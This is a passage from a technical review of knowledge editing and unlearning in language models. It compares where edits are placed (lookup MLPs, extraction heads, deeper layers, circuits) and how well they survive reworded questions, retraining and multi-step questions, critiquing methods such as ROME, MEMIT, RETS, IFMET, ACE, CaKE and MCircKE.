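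Oskin varied the strength of each editor and compared what it achieved for a given increase in loss on ordinary text. This is more informative than matching the updates by the size of the weight change, because the same change has different effects in matrices whose keys differ in length. Bringing the target word into the top ten raised loss by 0.0016 nats with a single MLP neuron and by 0.068 with a version of ROME without the gradient search. Standard ROME put the word first but raised loss by 0.611 nats. A comparison at one strength could have favored either approach, depending on whether it emphasized the word's rank or the increase in loss. For factual edits, the equivalent would be a curve of paraphrase generalization against specificity for each choice of modules.

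The experiment should be run separately for early subject attention and for extraction heads, with the best available edit at each site. For extraction heads, that edit probably has to change queries and keys as well as values. All versions should learn from the same prompts, and either all or none should have a scope detector.

The comparison should cover both single edits and batches of thousands. ROME's efficacy on single edits is already close to its maximum, so editing attention could improve only the results on paraphrases, related questions and side effects. With large batches, capacity becomes a constraint, so editing almost any additional weights might help.

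## Whether edits last longer at lookup MLPs or at extraction components

Edits can succeed initially at many sites in a model, so durability may be a better way to compare the sites. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York could go back to Paris when the question is asked in a different form or the model is trained further. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison so far between editing the MLPs that look up a fact and editing components chosen for their effect on the output, many of which extract it. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better, with fairly strong evidence when the question changes form and weaker evidence when the model is trained further.

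### Finding the two sets of components

For CounterFact, Guo and colleagues used path patching, which corrupts what one component sends to another and leaves all other connections intact. They measured the effect on the logit difference (LD), the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one. They began with the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output:

$$\text{direct effect}(c) = \text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\,c \to \text{output corrupted}}$$

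Components with a large direct effect form the extraction set $E$. They then corrupted only what each MLP sends to that set:

$$\text{lookup effect}(m) = \text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\,m \to E \text{ corrupted}}$$

Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4. If corrupting a head's direct path to the output cuts the lead to 2.5, the head has a direct effect of 1.5 and belongs to $E$. If corrupting what an early MLP sends to $E$ cuts the lead to 3.7, the MLP has a lookup effect of 0.3. MLPs with a lookup effect above 0.02 went into the lookup set.

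For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues instead trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vector at a given layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they took the MLPs in those layers as the lookup set. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport, but Guo and colleagues left these heads out because earlier research had assigned lookup mainly to MLPs.

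Guo and colleagues compared the lookup sets with weights chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate causal tracing faster. Both methods rank components by their effect on the final answer. They expected this to favor extraction components, which act on the answer directly, over lookup MLPs, whose effects are more diffuse. The table shows how much of each mechanism the sets contained for 16 CounterFact edits.

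| Set of weights | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50% | 60% | 9% |
| Causal tracing | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Lookup | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Attribution patching behaved as expected, but causal tracing selected more lookup weights (411 million) than extraction weights (317 million). Extraction covers more here than in most of this literature because it includes late MLPs that affect the output directly. Attention heads made up less than 3% of the extraction weights, so the experiment provides more evidence about how early MLPs differ from late ones than about how MLPs differ from attention heads.

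### The edits

The sports dataset covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In the main task, Guo and colleagues changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes to one of the other two. In a broader task, they changed every athlete in one sport to golf. They also edited 16 or 64 CounterFact facts at once, or 64 in four successive groups of 16. They used only CounterFact facts that the unedited model gave a probability above 50%, which avoids editing facts that the model never knew.

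They did not use ROME's formula. They fine-tuned the chosen weights and froze the rest, minimizing

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term raises the probability of the new object, the second preserves other facts from the same dataset, and the third preserves predictions on ordinary text. The lookup, tracing and random sets had the same number of trainable weights. Other baselines trained all MLPs or the whole model. On the training prompts, nearly all the edits worked about equally well.

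### When the question changes form

The differences appeared when the model had to choose an athlete's sport from a list of four instead of completing a sentence. In the main sports task, averaged over the three models, lookup edits led to the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other set.

A related experiment removed the sport of all basketball players without replacing it with another. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

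| Weights trained | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The result for attribution patching is the most informative. After its edit, the model no longer gave the answer at all on the sentence prompt, but it still chose "basketball" from a list three times out of four. In this dataset too, attribution patching favored later MLPs in all three models. The comparison with causal tracing is less clean because its edit had not fully worked on the original prompt. Training all the weights came within nine points of the lookup edit but lowered the MMLU score by about two points.

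Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact. They usually did best on ordinary rewordings too, but edits to random components did better on rewordings after the successive edits. When the edits changed every athlete in one sport to a golfer, most choices of weights performed about equally well, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple choice. Lookup edits also spread the new object to neighboring subjects somewhat less often.

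Two edits can train the same number of weights but change them by different amounts, so Guo and colleagues also trained masks that delete weights and compared masks of the same size. In the basketball task, the tracing sets needed fewer deletions to stop the model from giving the answer to the sentence prompt, but only deletions in the lookup MLPs carried over to multiple choice. On CounterFact, lookup masks again did best on multiple choice, but the masks did not differ significantly on rewordings or neighborhood prompts. Lookup edits therefore seem to have more of an advantage when a prompt's format changes than when its wording does.

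### When someone retrains the model

Guo and colleagues tested whether the original answers were still recoverable by retraining each edited model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes, then asking about the other half. They retrained for 20 iterations using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. If the model gives correct answers that the retraining never included, it must have kept some information about them.

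The original answer returned for as many as 63% of the held-out athletes after edits to the causal-tracing sets, and for about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among the three sports would give 33%, so only the higher figure is evidence that information survived.

Edits to lookup MLPs resisted retraining much better than edits to the components that tracing selected. But when Guo and colleagues trained the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs, those edits were "competitive" with lookup edits. Random MLPs did nearly as well even though choosing them requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

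The relearning evidence also depends on one task. In the golf task, every model regained all the original answers, as expected, since half the basketball players are enough to reveal the pattern. On CounterFact, retraining recovered less than 7% of the held-out answers wherever the edit was made, so the test could hardly distinguish between the sites. Even in the main task, the held-out half had only 8 or 32 athletes, which is enough to detect a gap of 43 points but probably not to rank the lookup set against the competitive baselines.

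### What the probes can show

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited and applied them to the edited ones. After tracing-based edits, the probes still detected the original sport in the early layers, with peak accuracy near 100%. After lookup edits, they detected the original sport least often and the new one earliest.

Much of this difference follows from the architecture. An edit in layer 20 cannot change the vectors in layer 8, so a probe at layer 8 will still detect the original sport however well the later edit works. The probe comparison also favors the lookup set because Guo and colleagues chose those layers by where probe accuracy rose. The probes do confirm that fine-tuning the early MLPs changed the information available to later layers. The model could have learned to produce the new answer without changing this information. In Gemma-2-9B,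 training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs changed this information about as well.

### Why an edit at lookup might last

To explain this, Guo and colleagues propose that a model has several ways to read a fact. One set of components may read the tower's location to complete a sentence, and another to choose between options A and B. After an edit to the first set, the second can still read "Paris", whereas an edit to the lookup MLPs changes what both sets read.

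The same idea could apply to retraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each athlete's vector contributes +1 to the score for the original sport, and the model names that sport whenever its final score is positive. An edit at extraction subtracts 2 for all edited athletes, leaving −1. If retraining on half of them shrinks the subtraction to 0.5, the score rises to +0.5 for every edited athlete, including those not used in the retraining. An edit at lookup changes each athlete's own value from +1 to −1, so retraining on half of them need not affect the rest.

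The second part of this argument depends on whether the edits share a change that retraining can undo, which is a slightly different question from where the edits are. Fine-tuning could make one shared change in the lookup layers, which would be easy to reverse, or it could make a separate change for each athlete in the extraction components.

The multiple-choice results, especially the failure of attribution patching, support the idea that several components read the same stored fact. The relearning results support it less well. Editing random MLPs should leave much of the lookup mechanism intact, yet those edits resisted retraining about as well as edits to the lookup MLPs did.

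A direct test would edit only extraction components, which Guo and colleagues did not do. Their causal-tracing sets mixed extraction, lookup and other weights. The learning rates also differed. For 64 athletes, the rate for the causal-tracing set was the same as for the lookup set in Gemma-7B, but twice as high in Llama-3-8B and five times as high in Gemma-2-9B. They tuned the rates without looking at the robustness tests, which is fair, but the fine-tuned edits may still have differed in size.

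Depth is another possible explanation, since lookup MLPs come early and extraction components late. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning the attention, the MLP or the whole layer at each depth. The edits succeeded at almost every location. Generalization to rewordings peaked at about layers 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The early peak nearly coincides with the lookup layers for sports, although Yang and colleagues chose their layers without analyzing lookup. For Llama-3-8B, they recommend editing an MLP matrix in layer 22, because editing later layers better preserved the model's general abilities. They tested 1,000 edits at once, so side effects may have mattered more than in the comparison by Guo and colleagues.

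### Later tests of whether the site matters

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly replicate the comparison between lookup and extraction on newer models. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (September 2026) cited three studies of how localization affects robustness and the success of an intervention. One was *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and the other two placed facts in known weights.

One of them is by Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They assigned each group of people its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights and updated only those weights when training on that group, so they knew which weights stored the details. They then compared three existing removal methods with simple gradient training restricted to those weights.

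To measure how precisely a method targeted those weights, Boglioni and colleagues calculated the probability that a weight from the correct set showed more sign of modification than one from outside it. Random targeting gives 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, which trains the whole model, scored 0.515 and the restricted training scored 0.915, although SimNPO removed the addresses nearly as well. When they then trained the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times, the models edited with restricted training leaked the fewest of the removed addresses. For phone and license numbers, restricted training had no advantage over SimNPO.

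Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found no significant benefit from knowing which weights store a fact when trying to remove it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on facts about fictitious authors, changing only the output weights of a random 10% of MLP neurons. Then they removed the facts by changing either those weights or an equal number elsewhere in the MLPs. Across four removal methods, changing the weights that stored the facts gave no significantly better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping others (all p-values exceeded 0.3). With one method in Llama, the scores were 0.593 for those weights and 0.586 for the others.

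The two results are compatible, because Lee and colleagues scored the models without retraining them. In both studies, changing weights that did not store a fact could remove it about as well as changing the weights that did. The other study then retrained its models and found a benefit from changing the storage weights, at least for email addresses. This supports the general claim that an edit lasts longer when it is made where the fact is stored. But both studies chose at random which weights would store the facts, so they cannot show whether an ordinary model stores facts in lookup MLPs.

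### Other reasons an edit might resist retraining

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, also found that MLPs were the best place to make removal last, but offered a different reason. The most effective targets were the matrices that determine whether a neuron is active: the first matrix of an ordinary MLP and the gate matrix of a gated one. Consider a neuron that receives $z = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ and writes $\sigma(z)\,w_{\text{out}}$. If $g$ is the error signal that arrives from the layers above, the gradients are

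$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out}}} = \sigma(z)\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{in}}} = \sigma'(z)\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot g)\,x.$$

When the neuron is fully silent, $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma'(z)$ are both zero, so further training changes neither its input weights nor its output weights. Its old contribution stays off, whether or not the neuron stored the fact.

This could explain why edits to random MLPs were hard to reverse by retraining in the sports task, since Guo and colleagues also trained the input and gate matrices. It cannot be the whole explanation, because edits to MLPs chosen by causal tracing were easy to reverse. ROME and MEMIT change only the output matrix, so their edits would not get this protection. Sondej and colleagues tested models of 14 million to about 1 billion parameters. The activation functions in most current models seldom reach exactly zero.

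Resistance to retraining can also depend on attention. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reports experiments on a small transformer trained to predict pairs of tokens. Swapping components between a model with ordinary unlearning and one built to resist relearning showed that the resistance depended on the attention weights. This result is a counterexample to any general rule that MLP edits last longer, but it is weak evidence about factual edits because the task involved no lookup of facts about a subject.

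The best site may also depend on the attack. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) found that removal in later layers protected better than removal in middle layers against membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in the training data. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the basic mechanism that makes unlearned models vulnerable to relearning is still poorly understood.

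### When later training has nothing to do with the edit

Later fine-tuning can also remove edits unintentionally. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material. The model lost ROME and MEMIT edits more readily than facts from its original training. Its retention of those original facts was about 80% both before and after fine-tuning. ROME edits survived best when the new material had the same format as the edited statements.

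Edits survived fine-tuning better when the edited layer was frozen. When Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, the model kept the edits as well as it kept its original facts. When they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned five layers at a time, the edits degraded most when those five were centered on layer 10.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025) shows that freezing the edited layers does not always preserve the edits. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B with AlphaEdit and then trained the model on commonsense questions. Efficacy fell from 100% to 57.8% when they trained only the edited layers, and to 60.3% when they trained only the other layers. An edit at the storage site therefore depends on unedited layers to supply its key and read its value. Wen and Zhang may have found better protection because they froze every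 layer up to the threshold, including those around the edit.

Cheng and colleagues also report that training all layers removed far fewer edits, leaving efficacy at 90.6%. This figure may be an error, because it matches a result for GPT-2 XL elsewhere in the paper. Llama-2 scored between 48.6% and 56.9% there after the same number of AlphaEdit edits and three types of fine-tuning.

Losing an edit does not necessarily bring the original fact back. In one example, an edit changed the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning, the model output London. The return of held-out answers in the sports experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the original fact survived than a low score for the new object after further training.

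## Which sites carry an edit to other relations and multi-step questions

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York should last, leave the tower's other relations alone, and still apply when the location is one step in a longer question. The last two requirements are in tension. To protect other relations, the edit should act only on questions about location, but to work in multi-step questions, it also needs to act when the wording is far from the edited prompt.

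ROME and MEMIT often fail on both other relations and multi-step questions. Because their key identifies the subject but not the relation, attention heads can retrieve the new object for the wrong relation, as Wang and colleagues observed. The problem persists in recent models. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The edited models preferred the new object in 70–75% of questions about other relations of the same subject, compared with 2–6% before editing.

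### Editing where the model has read the relation

One remedy is to edit at the final token, where the residual stream can contain both the subject and the relation. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called RETS. Like ROME, RETS rewrites the output matrix of an MLP, but in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL rather than layer 18.

They chose the layer partly with the logit lens. For each relation they collected 200 possible answers, such as languages for "is a native speaker of", and counted how many appeared among the top 50 words at the final token. The count rose until about layer 36 and then leveled off. They conclude that the model gathers candidate answers for the relation and then extracts the right one, which resembles what the relation heads found in Pythia do. Causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens also pointed to the final token. That result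 is less informative because the model produces its answer there, so restoring a late vector at that token should help in any case.

The keys at this site contain too little information about the subject. The average cosine similarity was 0.54 between keys for different subjects with the same relation, but only 0.39 between keys for paraphrases. An edit to the tower's location would therefore tend to spread more readily to the Louvre than to a rewording of the question. To limit the spread to other subjects, RETS collects final-token keys $K_r$ from 20,000 prompts about various subjects and replaces the matrix $C$ in ROME's formula with $C + K_rK_r^T$.

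In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, the unrelated key $(0.6, 0.8)$ received 60% of the correction. Its share falls to 37% if $K_r$ includes that key once, and to 8% if $K_r$ includes it ten times.

The table shows results for GPT-2 XL from two separate tests, one on 10,000 CounterFact edits and one on 1,000.

| Method | Edits tested | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
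| ROME | 10,000 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 10,000 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the added keys | 10,000 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 61.3 |
| RETS | 1,000 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 79.3 |

RETS scored 18 points higher than MEMIT on relation specificity, but 8 points lower on paraphrases and 9 points lower on neighboring subjects. In one example, an edit changed the footballer Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. With ROME, the edit also changed the model's output for his club to Shanghai Shenhua, while with RETS the output remained FC Barcelona.

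Without the added keys, the neighborhood score falls by half. But the keys also make generated text less fluent. The fluency score was 627 in the unedited model, 626 after editing without the keys, and 577 after editing with them. The protected prompts also came from CounterFact, so many of them probably resemble the test prompts closely. The neighborhood score might be lower for relations that the protected set does not cover.

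An edit can also protect other relations without moving to the final token. Ye and colleagues kept MEMIT's site and lowered the learning rate of its search for the new value from 0.5 to 0.01. The usual rate produces vectors far longer than those the model normally forms at the subject. On Llama-3.1-8B, the slower search did better on every measure than a version of MEMIT with constraints designed to keep edits from spreading to other relations. Part of the failure that the RETS paper attributes to the subject's position may therefore come from how ROME and MEMIT optimize the value.

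A late edit at the final token also seems poorly suited to multi-step questions. In "The mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands is", the model must identify the city before it can look up the mayor. An edit in layer 36 would supply "New York" too late for that lookup, or would make the model give the city as its answer. Liu and colleagues did not test such questions.

### How a two-step question passes through the layers

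To complete "The centerpiece of the 1889 World's Fair stands in the city of", the model must first identify the centerpiece, the Eiffel Tower, and then look up where it stands. Researchers call the tower the bridge entity because it links the two facts. A ROME-style edit to the tower's location sits in an early or middle layer and responds to the tower's key. But the tower may not appear in the residual stream until after that layer, in which case the edit has no effect and later layers still supply Paris.

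In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-J on two-step prompts such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", where the bridge entity is Spain and the answer is Madrid. Under the logit lens, the bridge entity peaked at the final token in layers 15 to 17, before the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named Spain directly, there was no such peak before the answer.

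To test whether the answer depends on the bridge entity, researchers altered the final token's vector at a given layer so that "Spain" received the lowest score of any word while the score for "Madrid" stayed about the same. They then let the model continue. The final probability of "Madrid" fell most when they made this change in layers 17 to 19. Suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect.

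They then repeated the intervention on MLP outputs, found an effect in layers 17 to 21, and concluded that deeper MLPs use the bridge entity to retrieve the second fact. This step is weaker because they measured the answer in the same output they had just changed. If the output directions for "Spain" and "Madrid" are similar, removing one also reduces the other, even if the MLP has not retrieved the second fact.

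Evidence from newer models supports the general order. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied the 32-layer Llama-3-8B by inserting a vector into an unrelated prompt and reading what the model then wrote. In questions the model answered correctly, they first detected the bridge entity at the end of the phrase describing it, at layer 6 on average. It appeared at the final token around layer 13, and the answer followed around layer 19. Replacing the bridge entity at the final token changed the answer to match in 85% of cases in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. For example, replacing France with China in a question about a country's currency should give "renminbi".

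If edits fail because of layer order, an early-layer edit should work better when the edited fact comes first in the chain, and a late-layer edit should work better when it comes second. Yao and colleagues compared ROME, which edited layer 5, with WISE, which trains a copy of a late-layer MLP and uses it instead of the original when the input resembles an edit. The table gives accuracy on multi-step questions.

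| Method and model | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| WISE, Llama-3-8B | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| WISE, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 33.6 |

The two methods differ in many ways besides depth, but comparing results within each row avoids that problem. Question difficulty alone can't explain the results either, because the two methods do better on opposite positions. This is good evidence that depth matters, although the difference for ROME in Qwen is small.

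Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap with PMET, the MEMIT variant that edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. On selected two-step questions, accuracy was 64.3% when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. On benchmark questions whose edited facts came at the end of the chain, editing only reduced how often the model gave the original answer from 44% to 42%.

Layer order cannot be the whole explanation, because PMET answered only 12% of questions correctly on the full benchmark even when the edited facts came first. ROME also scores low in that column of the table. Unedited models have similar trouble with facts they can recall. In questions that Llama-3-8B consistently failed, the bridge entity was detectable at the final token only 18% of the time, and in those cases at about layer 21. Copying the vector from the end of the descriptive phrase to the final token often corrected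 these answers. A successful edit can therefore fail in a longer question because the model does not carry the intermediate answer to the final token.

### Adding an edit in deeper layers

The most direct response to layer order is to put the new fact where the second lookup happens. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* proposes writing the same ROME edit into layers 5 to 20, so that a copy is available at several depths. Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, starts with an ordinary PMET edit, then adds a second round that edits layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J at the final token, using two-step prompts in which the edited fact comes second. To change Spain's capital to Hartford, the second round would use the prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The extra facts, such as Barcelona being in Spain, come from WikiData.

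On the full MQuAKE subset of 3,000 questions, accuracy rose from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0% with IFMET. For questions whose edited facts came last, it rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. A smaller test in GPT-J removed one feature of the method at a time:

| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Efficacy | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.9 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 | 69.9 |
| Deeper edit only | 23.1 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
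| Both rounds, but single-step prompts in the deeper layers | 17.7 | 100.0 | 77.7 |
| Both rounds, but two-step prompts in the early layers | 15.1 | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| Both rounds, but the deeper edit not at the final token | 18.1 | 88.2 | 78.6 |

Neither the deeper site nor the two-step prompts helped much alone. In the key-value view, this is because an MLP edit acts only on inputs that resemble its key. At layer 17, the final token's vector probably differs depending on whether "Spain" was inferred or appeared in the prompt. The two-step prompts supply the right key, but only at a layer that the bridge entity has already reached. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern.

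The number of edited weights cannot explain the gain. The deeper edit alone changes five layers, one fewer than PMET, but scores seven points higher. A version that uses single-step prompts for the deeper layers edits as many matrices as the full method, but scores less than two points above PMET.

Some of the improvement may come from training on questions much like the test questions, since the two-step prompts used the same relations as the benchmark. When Llama-2-7B generated the extra facts itself, accuracy was 26.9%, close to the 28.4% with WikiData, so the method does not need a carefully prepared set of facts. The drop in specificity is larger, at almost nine points in GPT-J.

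### Editing layers chosen by neuron attribution

IFMET chooses its deeper layers from averages over many prompts. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) looks for the individual MLP neurons involved. A value neuron is one whose output, when added, raises the log-probability of the answer. A query neuron activates later value neurons and need not promote the answer itself. Its score is the inner product $v \cdot w$, where $v$ is the vector it writes and $w$ is the later neuron's input weights. The score is large when the query neuron strongly activates the later one.

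Disabling the 100 leading query neurons in layer 16 of GPT-J reduced performance on two-step questions by 46%, and doing so in layer 18 reduced it by 62%. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19. This suggests that neurons for the bridge entity activate neurons for the answer. The editing method ACE then applies PMET's update to the layers with the highest query and value scores, using multi-step prompts.

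On a filtered version of the benchmark, ACE averaged 46.5% in GPT-J, compared with 38.6% for MEMIT and 37.0% for PMET. In Qwen3-8B it averaged 58.2%, compared with 28.8% for ROME, the next best method. But in GPT-J, MEMIT outscored ACE by 64.3% to 45.3% when only one fact in the chain had changed.

Several features of the experiment make the site's contribution hard to judge. Yang and colleagues selected layers by running the model on all the multi-step questions in the dataset, which gave ACE information that the other editors lacked. ACE also succeeded more often on the edited fact itself, with an efficacy of 99.8 against 62.8 for MEMIT in GPT-J, which must account for some of its advantage on longer questions. The main comparison leaves out IFMET, the closest existing method. Yang and colleagues also describe GPT-J's value layers as 28, 29 and 30, which cannot be right because the model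 has only 28 layers.

Leaving out the three most important query layers lowered ACE's score in GPT-J from 46.5% to 38.8%, and leaving out the two most important value layers lowered it to 34.0%. In Qwen3-8B, the same omissions lowered it from 58.2% to 45.3% and 34.7%. These drops show that editing the omitted layers helped, but editing fewer layers also makes the edit smaller, which could itself lower the score. Yang and colleagues would have needed to edit other layers in their place to show that these particular layers matter.

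### Training on tasks that use the new fact

CaKE relies on training data instead of a choice of layer. Its designers argue that the model needs practice in using a new fact at different points of a computation. Suppose an edit changes a person's citizenship from Switzerland to Japan. CaKE trains the model on three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain statements** of the new fact, in several wordings.
- **Tasks that delay the lookup.** The prompt describes three people by the color of their clothes and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to work out who that is before it can use the fact.
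- **Tasks that build on the fact.** The prompt gives the page of a book on which each country appears and asks which page mentions the person's country of citizenship.

The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary, so the tasks do not reveal answers to the benchmark's questions. CaKE then trains small LoRA matrices in the MLPs of every layer.

CaKE is best compared with ordinary LoRA training on the plain facts. In Llama-3-8B, multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE was 57.3% with CaKE and 27.6% with LoRA, but LoRA had also learned the facts less well, with 66.0% accuracy on the individual steps against 90.6% for CaKE. The comparison is fairer in Llama-3-70B, where the two methods were almost equal on individual steps (93.1% and 93.5%). Multi-hop accuracy there was 65.4% with CaKE and 53.2% with LoRA. This gain of about 12 points is a better estimate of what the extra tasks contribute than the 30 points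 in the smaller model, although the effect could also depend on model size.

CaKE does not change attention weights. If its edits succeed because later layers apply the new fact to an inferred subject, then changing MLPs can be enough, provided the changes cover the layers where the lookup happens. In that case, the existing heads can carry the new information.

### Updating the components that a question depends on

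Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, argue that editing storage is insufficient and that the components that route information must change too. Their method, MCircKE, builds a multi-step prompt from the edited fact's chain and pairs it with a prompt about a different subject. It might pair a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country with the same question about Lionel Messi's. It then scores each connection $e$ between components:

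$$\text{score}(e) = (c_e - r_e)\cdot\frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5}{5}$$

Here $c_e$ is what the connection carries for the original prompt and $r_e$ is what it carries for the other one. Each $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what the connection carries, measured at one of five points on the way from one prompt to the other. The gradient at a single point can be near zero even for an important connection, and averaging reduces that risk. MCircKE keeps the highest-scoring connections (10,000 in GPT-2 XL) and trains LoRA matrices only in the attention and MLP weights those connections involve.

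Zhao and colleagues also tested individual heads in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They ran the model on a prompt with the wrong subject, restored one head's output from the correct run, and measured how much of the right answer's lead returned. They did this for the bridge entity and the final answer, over 100 cases. Of 720 heads, 54 had an average effect of at least 1%. Fourteen mainly restored the bridge entity, nine mainly restored the final answer, and 31 restored both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the final-answer heads.

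This fits a division of labor by depth, but only a loose one because there is so much overlap. The bridge measurement also used a separate question that asked for the bridge entity directly, so it shows that a head helps produce "Portugal" when Portugal is the answer, but not that the head passes "Portugal" to the next lookup in a longer question.

The editing results below are for GPT-2 XL, with multi-hop accuracy for GPT-2 Large in the last column.

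| Method | Weights trained | Prompts | Single-step accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy | GPT-2 Large, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | one MLP | edited fact | 61.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| LoRA | whole model | edited fact | 52.9 | 25.6 | 24.1 |
| CaKE | MLPs in all layers | fact and tasks | 76.7 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| MCircKE | circuit | edited fact | 73.9 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| MCircKE with CaKE's data | circuit | fact and tasks | 77.4 | 49.4 | 47.3 |

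The "reasoning gap" in the paper's title is ROME's drop from 61.5% to 12.5%. Some drop is inevitable, because answering a multi-step question requires every fact in the chain, and the model had failed to learn nearly 40% of the edited facts. But MCircKE's much smaller drop, from 73.9% to 49.0%, suggests that missing facts are not ROME's main problem.

A further test on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large compared different choices of weights:

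| Weights trained | Single-step accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| Random connections, as many as in the circuit | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| Circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |

These multi-hop scores nearly match MCircKE's and LoRA's results on two-step questions elsewhere in the paper, so the sample probably contained only two-step questions. Training the whole model instead of all MLPs added 13 points to multi-hop accuracy but only 2.5 to single-step accuracy, which is the best evidence here for changing attention. However, training the whole model also changes more parameters, and Zhao and colleagues did not test a circuit restricted to its MLPs or to its attention heads.

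### Whether the site, the prompts or the number of parameters matters most

The number of parameters edited is the weakest explanation for why some edits carry over to multi-step questions. Editing MCircKE's circuit worked far better than editing the whole model, and IFMET's deeper edit worked better than editing more layers near the bottom. Size still matters up to a point. When Zhao and colleagues kept only 100 to 300 connections, single-step accuracy stayed near 62%, but accuracy on four-step questions fell to about 25%. It stopped improving beyond about 2,000 connections. To carry over to multi-step questions, an edit seems to need to change enough of the right weights, and changing others does not help.

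The training prompts and the edited site both matter, and each can partly replace the other. In GPT-2 XL, CaKE, which adds prompts, scored 15 points higher than ordinary LoRA training. MCircKE, which restricts training to the circuit, scored 23 points higher without extra prompts. Combining them scored barely higher than MCircKE alone, and slightly lower in GPT-2 Large. CaKE may teach the model to use a fact along the paths that MCircKE selects in advance. But in IFMET, the deeper site and the two-step prompts worked only together. This may be because IFMET fits a matrix to particular keys and so needs prompts that produce those keys, while gradient training can adjust several components at once.

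MCircKE uses information about the test to choose where to edit, because it finds each circuit with a prompt that chains together the original facts behind the benchmark question. In practice, someone who updates the tower's location does not know whether the next user will ask about the city's mayor, population or baseball team. A fairer test would use one chain to find the circuit and a different one to question the edited model. The method might pass, since circuits for different questions overlapped more than random sets of the same size, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

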